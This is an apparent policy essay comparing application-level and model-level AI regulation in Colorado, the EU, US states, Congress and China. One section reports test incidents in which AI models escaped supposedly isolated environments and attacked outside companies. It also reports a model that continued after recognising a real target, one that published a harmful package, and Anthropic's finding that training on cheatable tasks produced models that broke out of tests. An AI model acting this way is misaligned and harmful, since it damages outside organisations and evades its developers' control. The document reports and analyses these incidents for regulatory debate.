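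## Whether rules on applications reach the harms in dispute

A rule on applications places duties on the people who sell or use a product, so it works only if such people exist and are willing to obey it. Whether each condition holds depends on the harm in dispute.

| Harm | Example | Who could obey a rule on applications |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful user makes a mistake | An employer's screening program rejects a qualified applicant | The employer and the firm that sold the program |
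| Someone ignores the law | A fraudster clones a grandson's voice | Not the fraudster, but perhaps a company whose services the fraudster needs |
| A model does damage outside any product | A model under test breaks into another company's computers | Nobody, unless the law treats the test itself as a use |

### A job applicant in Colorado

Colorado's law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shows how an application rule deals with a lawful user's mistake. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026), it covers tools that process personal data and materially influence important decisions in areas such as employment, education, lending and insurance. Suppose a company in Denver uses a program to rank job applicants, and the program ranks a qualified accountant too low to get an interview. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*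 (2026) describes the company's main duties:

1. Before using the program, the company must give notice. A prominent public posting is enough.
2. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the program played. It must also give her a simple way to find out the program's name, who developed it and where the data about her came from.
3. If she asks, it must explain how to correct wrong data. Where commercially reasonable, it must also have a trained person with authority to overrule the program reconsider her application.

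If the program had wrongly recorded that she lacked a professional licence, these steps would probably reveal the error. They work less well if the data are right but the program underrates everyone who has taken a career break. The law doesn't let her correct a score or a prediction, so she would depend on a reviewer who may see only her application and miss the pattern.

The duties are the same whether the program runs on an open or a closed model, as supporters of application rules want. But the law generally exempts organisations covered by federal health privacy law, so most hospitals could use a triage tool without these duties. Individuals also can't sue over a missing notice, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*.

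### Two broad laws that started late

Colorado had passed a stronger law in 2024, the first comprehensive state law on AI. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes, assess their systems' effects every year and report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. A yearly assessment might have revealed that the system underrated people with career breaks.

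The 2024 law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and attempts to amend it failed in 2025. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes significant criticism from industry and a legal challenge in federal court. Legislators moved the starting date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May. The new law drops all the duties just described. It also limits developers' liability to uses they intended, advertised or agreed to by contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

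Business groups also objected to the narrower version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to give companies at least 12 months after it published its final rules. He also complained that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost.

Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026. The AI company xAI, which is challenging the law, then had 28 days to ask a federal court to block it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. Companies therefore have to prepare for 1 January without knowing whether or when enforcement will begin.

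The EU's rules for high-risk applications are also late. They cover uses such as analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

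The postponement will affect some products well beyond those dates. If a hiring program first goes on sale in November 2027, its developer can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements as long as the design doesn't change. The regulation also moves machinery out of the AI Act's main system and into machinery law, a change that Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML had requested, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*. This is closer to the sector-by-sector approach that Britain favoured in 2023.

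Civil society groups opposed the changes. Amnesty International's open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* objected that the Commission had not assessed their impact or consulted the public adequately. It argued that people would go without timely protection from biometric identification and from AI in schools. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE considered a delay unavoidable, arguing in *AI omnibus* (2026) that companies couldn't realistically comply without standards, guidance or working authorities.

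Some companies that had asked for rules on applications in 2023 later didn't support them. Euronews (2025) reported that in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that included the high-risk rules. This suggests that companies sometimes favor application rules mainly to avoid model rules, although asking for a pause isn't the same as opposing a law, and the missing standards were a real problem.

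Neither delay shows that application rules fail to prevent harm, because neither set of rules has applied yet. But the delays are evidence against the idea that application rules are politically easier than rules on models. A broad application law needs standards for many products and affects far more companies than a law on frontier models, so it has more opponents.

### What a deployer can find out about a model

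An employer can't easily judge a screening program without knowing something about how it works. Colorado will require developers to tell deployers, such as employers, what a tool is for, how not to use it, what kinds of data it was trained on, what its limitations are and how to monitor it. However, a firm that builds a hiring program on someone else's open-weight model may not know all of this.

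An employer's main source of information about a model is usually the model card. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 75.2% had cards with some safety information. But only 183 of the cards used a term related to harmful bias, which is probably the most important subject for an employer. Warnings were often as vague as "may generate harmful content", and didn't explain how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards failed. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way whether a model had been trained on another model's outputs, so users couldn't trace the source of its behavior.

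Choosing a popular model doesn't get a firm better documentation, because downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how fully developers documented their models. Colorado's rule doesn't ensure full documentation, since it requires developers to describe the training data only as far as they know it. A firm that builds on a poorly documented model will have less to pass on.

The employer can make up for some of this by testing the program. Without knowing the training data, it could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a career break and compare the rankings. But it will find only the problems it thinks to look for. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card stating which models influenced a new model, how the developer shaped its behaviour and how it performed in safety tests. A law requiring this card would regulate models, but it would help deployers comply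 with rules on applications. IBM and Howard already accept this kind of disclosure.

### Reaching people who ignore the law

Fraudsters won't obey rules that require them to post a notice or arrange a human review. The law can punish them after the fact, if the police find them. It can also place duties on the law-abiding companies that fraudsters depend on.

Some of those companies run models for other people. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to watch for misuse. This requirement should work best for the largest open models, which most people can run only on rented computers. Neither the requirement nor removing a voice-cloning model from a download site would stop a fraudster who already has the model on their own laptop.

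Companies that make DNA to order are better placed to prevent misuse, because they control a physical material that someone building a virus needs, and online fraud requires nothing as scarce. Screening fails if the customer can find a supplier that doesn't screen or can print the DNA at home, so a law would have to cover every supplier and DNA printers as well.

The EU has extended an application rule on sexual images to cover some developers. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Act has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies to deployers who use AI for this purpose and to companies that sell systems intended for it. It also applies to companies whose systems foreseeably and repeatably produce such material, unless they have reasonable safeguards.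 The safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification".

Under that last condition, the publisher of an open image model probably has to stop people from getting around its safeguards by simply rewording a request, but may not have to stop determined fine-tuning. When people do get around the safeguards, the European Union expects the company to make corrections that are reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source. Publishers can't correct private copies of open models, so the ban will probably work better against "nudification" apps and websites than against those copies.

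Civil liability could give developers a reason to prevent misuse even when nobody can catch the misuser. Howard, for example, would hold negligent developers responsible. But Mishcon de Reya points out that no court has yet decided whether it is negligent to publish weights that someone later uses in a large attack.

Legislators may narrow this route further. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that the bill would protect developers that had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. Under the bill, a developer that had been merely careless could escape liability for the largest harms.

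### When models under test attacked other companies

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities, and it believed it had isolated them from the internet (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a way onto the internet on 8 July, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and entered its systems between 11 and 13 July. No person had told them to do this. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which carried out most of the intrusion, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

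Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. In its later technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

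To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried closed models through commercial services, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack, but added that it was not arguing against safeguards on closed services.

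OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

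Of the three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the public registry's automatic checks removed it. The newest model, an internal research version, stopped once it decided that its target was real. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but companies run so many tests that even rare failures can affect outsiders.

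On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. To study the cause, the company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models didn't behave as badly. This is evidence that mistakes in training can make a model dangerous before anyone builds a product on it.

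### Which rules would have covered the tests?

A list of high-risk applications would not have covered these incidents, because nobody was screening applicants, treating patients or selling anything. Howard's version of application rules comes closer to covering them, since it would apply to a model that its developer connects to outside systems before release. But OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their tests were isolated, so neither had knowingly made such a connection. To prevent these accidents, his rule would also have to cover models that might escape.

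Computer-crime law doesn't fit well either. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the main American statute requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. A negligence claim might have a better chance, since OpenAI chose to run models skilled at hacking without their usual safeguards. In that respect the incidents support Howard's view that ordinary liability law can reach a careless developer, though only after the damage is done.

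Existing laws on frontier models arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, but three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A bill introduced in Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure cited the incident, but its reporting duty would exclude structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

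The incidents support regulating developers before release. Because the tests caused the damage, a law that requires dangerous-capability testing should also require developers and their partners to do it securely. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have more information about the unreleased models that companies use internally, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed rules on companies could provide.

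New AI laws aren't the only possible remedy. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the OpenAI incident is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. In Anthropic's case, checking the internet connection before each test would probably have prevented the intrusions, whatever was wrong with the models.

These incidents support both sides of the argument about open weights. All the intruding models were closed, so keeping weights private didn't prevent the harm. But OpenAI's models were running without the safeguards on its public service, and Anthropic believes that its own public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Anyone can run an open model without such safeguards, so if open models become as capable as the ones in these tests, many more people could cause similar harm, by accident or on purpose.

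Hugging Face's response supports the other side. Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. But it is only one incident, and open weights were not the only possible solution. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models, which should reduce refusals. A company in that programme still has to send its records to someone else's computers, and it must have joined before an attack begins.

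## How governments have combined the two approaches since 2023

The EU regulates both models and applications in a single law. In the United States, some states regulate frontier models, others regulate particular uses, and Congress has not passed a general law on either. China began by regulating services offered to the public, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on some of the technology behind them.

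### The EU's duties on models

The AI Act classifies an application as high-risk based on its purpose, and a general-purpose model as posing a "systemic risk" based on its capabilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk application to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into civilian or military planes. Ng compared models to motors to argue that the law should not regulate them. The Act instead imposes fairly light requirements on most models and substantial ones on the most powerful.

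The high-risk rules won't start until December 2027, but some application rules already apply. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have required chatbots to disclose that they are automated and deepfakes to carry labels, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk or prohibited uses, or anything subject to the transparency rules. The maker of a triage tool therefore has the same duties whether it sells the tool or gives it away.

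For models, *Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it, gives every developer of a general-purpose model four duties:

1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to the authorities on request.
2. Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
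4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Developers of open models can be exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, they must use a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption is meant to help research and economic growth, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* gives the legislators' view that a model published this way is already highly transparent. The last two duties, on copyright and training data, still apply because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* notes, publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it. This reasoning is sound, since most downloads are now of models whose developers disclose no training data.

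Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* limits it to models that have a free and open-source licence and aren't monetised. Under *Recital 103*, a developer can lose the exemption by charging for the model or selling technical support for it, but putting the model on a site like Hugging Face doesn't count as monetisation. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

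The exemption also has a drawback for companies that build on open models. The medical software firm in the earlier example could download and test an exempt model, but the developer wouldn't have to tell the firm about the model's known limitations. The firm would still have to meet every requirement for a high-risk triage tool.

### When the EU's exemption ends

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross this threshold. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

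Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce any risks the models pose to the EU as a whole. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that hold them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

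None of this forbids a developer to publish a model's weights, but some of the European Commission's powers would be of little use afterwards. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That would work for a closed model, but not for copies of an open one that people had already downloaded. For open models, the law therefore depends almost entirely on the assessment before release, and on whether developers consider how easily other people could remove the safeguards. Mondaq notes that the Act counts the possible removal of safeguards among the factors that influence systemic risk.

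### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers of models released before that date, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice they can use to demonstrate compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

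Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI traced the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own models. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model faces a fine of up to 1% or €7.5 million.

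The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Mondaq reports that the companies asked about missing training summaries had also stayed out of the informal discussions. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received requests too. These requests matter for open weights because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models.

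The first penalties may concern closed models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the tests in which their models attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, it has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission agrees, the EU's rules on models would cover a kind of accident that a list of high-risk applications does not.

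### A federal report and a Californian veto

The first official US recommendation on open weights came in July 2024, when the NTIA delivered *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report requested in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The agency advised against immediate restrictions. To decide on later ones, it proposed that the government collect evidence about the risks, judge whether they had become serious enough to act on, and then respond, if necessary by restricting access to certain models. The report had no legal force, and President Trump revoked Biden's order six months later. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which told agencies to support open models and left the decision to publish a model to its developer.

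California's legislature had meanwhile passed a much stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could be shut down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

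Critics said the bill would damage open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that people would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if its developer had to be able to shut it down. But by then, legislators had limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled.

Another objection, harder to answer, was that the developer's duty of care extended to altered copies of its model. Someone who fine-tuned the model would take over responsibility only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million, and removing a model's safeguards costs almost nothing by comparison. If a model could do critical harm without its safeguards, its developer might have had to leave it unpublished to show reasonable care. Open-source developers saw this as a hidden ban. People who want limits on publishing dangerous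 models would say the bill was working as intended.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Ng had made both arguments against rules on models, but they support different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a legislature could cover more models or test for abilities instead of size, but it should regulate applications if the danger depends on the setting. Newsom's second objection is also weak against this bill, because its supporters were worried about weapons and cyberattacks, which can happen without a company putting the model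 to a sensitive use.

### The transparency laws of California and New York

Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. Their 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that followed it closely. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Unlike SB 1047,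 the law doesn't require developers to withhold a dangerous model.

The law has no exemption for open models, but it accommodates them. The safety plan has to explain how the company protects its unreleased weights, so a company that plans to publish its weights doesn't have to promise to keep them secret. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. This resembles the idea of marginal risk, except that a developer can't excuse its model by showing that another foundation model already provides the same information.

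New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes with legislators, who passed them in March 2026. The changes removed the prohibition and made the law much more like California's. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and makes no exception for open models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

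Both states therefore chose to make developers explain their decisions rather than to restrict what developers can release. An open developer can comply at little extra cost. But if a developer's own plan allows it to publish a model with dangerous abilities, neither law gives officials a clear way to stop the release.

President Trump has tried to discourage laws like these. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to contest them through a task force. The order also made states with AI laws deemed "onerous" ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

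### Voluntary testing in Washington

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 responded to Mythos and other models that can find serious flaws in software. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, companies can choose to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The order doesn't require a licence or let the government prevent a release.

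The White House presented the detailed framework to technology companies on 4 August without publishing it. According to three people familiar with the policy, cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), it would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempt open-weight models. A separate Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, said officials had told American companies that the exemption included their Chinese rivals. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, so the exact wording of the exemption is unknown.

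In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with Trump. It is also voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It leaves room for future regulation. Because the accord is with companies, it could lead Meta and Nvidia to have their open models audited, even though the testing framework exempts those models. Chinese developers are not part of the accord.

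### What Congress is considering

Two proposals in Congress would make some duties compulsory. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised these terms from a Reuters report. No text had been published, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models.

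It is unclear from the reported terms whether the Senate bill would cover open models. Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with models advanced enough to qualify, and all three keep their best models closed. If the bill did cover open models, the power to block a release would matter more for them than for closed ones, because it would apply before anyone had a copy.

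The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is further along. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Saxena, they would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the order could cover development and internal use, it could apply to a model like the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face. It could also stop a company from publishing weights, but would achieve much less once the weights were public.

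Most of the argument about the bill concerns state laws. An earlier draft, published in June, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois to become federal matters. The draft would have combined the two approaches, with the federal government regulating how companies build models and states such as Colorado regulating how employers and lenders use them.

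One argument for this division is that a company trains a model once for the whole country, while a state may have its own rules on hiring or insurance. The industry also wants to avoid following many different laws. CCIA, a trade association, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Opponents feared that Congress would replace the states' protections with weaker ones. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor for AI laws into a federal ceiling.

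Trahan has since moved closer to the critics' position. As introduced in July, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November she published a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. If Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour limit, but the federal rule would replace California's 15-day limit. Under the July version, Congress could have replaced New York's limit with a longer one.

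The bill may lose some support because of the change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to it and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

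Democrats will then control both chambers, and many want stronger rules, but Trump can veto what they pass. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

### Chinese models in American companies

The Republican chairs of two House committees focused on the use of open-weight models. In a report of 20 November 2026, they warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and said that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from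 House chairmen* (November 2026).

Their proposal is a rule on applications, although it depends on where a model comes from as well as what it does. A power company would have to use a different model, but a researcher could still download K3. The government could enforce the rule through its own contracts and wouldn't have to remove the weights from the internet, which is impossible. The rule would do nothing about criminals who use the same models. The report is only a recommendation, and the chairs' party loses its House majority in January.

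### China's rules on services and exports

China's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, have applied since 15 August 2023 to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information, handle complaints and remove illegal content, including material that the government regards as subversive. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

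The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Publishing model weights therefore doesn't generally trigger these duties, but a company that builds a public chatbot on the same weights must meet all of them. The rules resemble application rules because they apply to services. Unlike the EU's high-risk list, though, they cover a general chatbot whatever people use it for, so legislators didn't have to predict its uses.

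On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but would still let them offer those models to foreigners through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

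The list was still a draft in early December. Until a final version takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). If the final rules follow the draft, foreign users will keep the open models they already have, but the Chinese government could delay or block some future ones.

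### Opposite exemptions for open models

The differences are clearest for a frontier model. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and releases it in Europe and California. In the last row, the company is instead Chinese and its model uses one of the listed technologies.

| Rule | If the company only sells access | If it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
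| EU AI Act | Documentation, tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The same |
| California's SB 53 | A safety plan, a report on the model and incident reports | The same |
| US testing framework | An invitation to give the government early access | Exempt |
| China's draft export controls | No licence for use through a website, app or API | A simplified licence |

In the EU, an open-source licence reduces a developer's paperwork unless the model is very capable. According to Recital 104 of the AI Act, a published model already reveals much of what the required documents would contain, but transparency isn't a sufficient reason to excuse a developer from dealing with systemic risk. A model that can help someone attack a power grid can do so under any licence. The weakness of this approach is that efficient open models like Kimi K2 can fall below the compute threshold for systemic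 risk, though the Commission can still designate them individually.

The US government hasn't published its reasons for exempting open models. The closest thing to an official explanation came in August, when Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American versions of it. He also said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a better explanation for making the framework voluntary than for leaving out open models, since a voluntary test would burden their developers no more than it burdens OpenAI.

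Other arguments for the exemption are stronger. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the best American models, so the government may reasonably begin with closed models, which reach new abilities first. A voluntary American scheme would also have little influence over developers in China. Once a company has published a model's weights, officials can test the model without asking permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3 in September.

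Testing after publication can warn defenders, but it can't prevent a dangerous release. The exemption therefore removes the early check for the models where it matters most. Amodei had asked for compulsory tests of both open and closed models, and The Straits Times called the decision a setback for him. For now the practical loss is probably small, because the leading open models come from Chinese companies that might have declined to take part anyway. The loss would be larger if an American company published a model as capable as the best closed ones, because the federal government would have no arrangement for seeing it before release.
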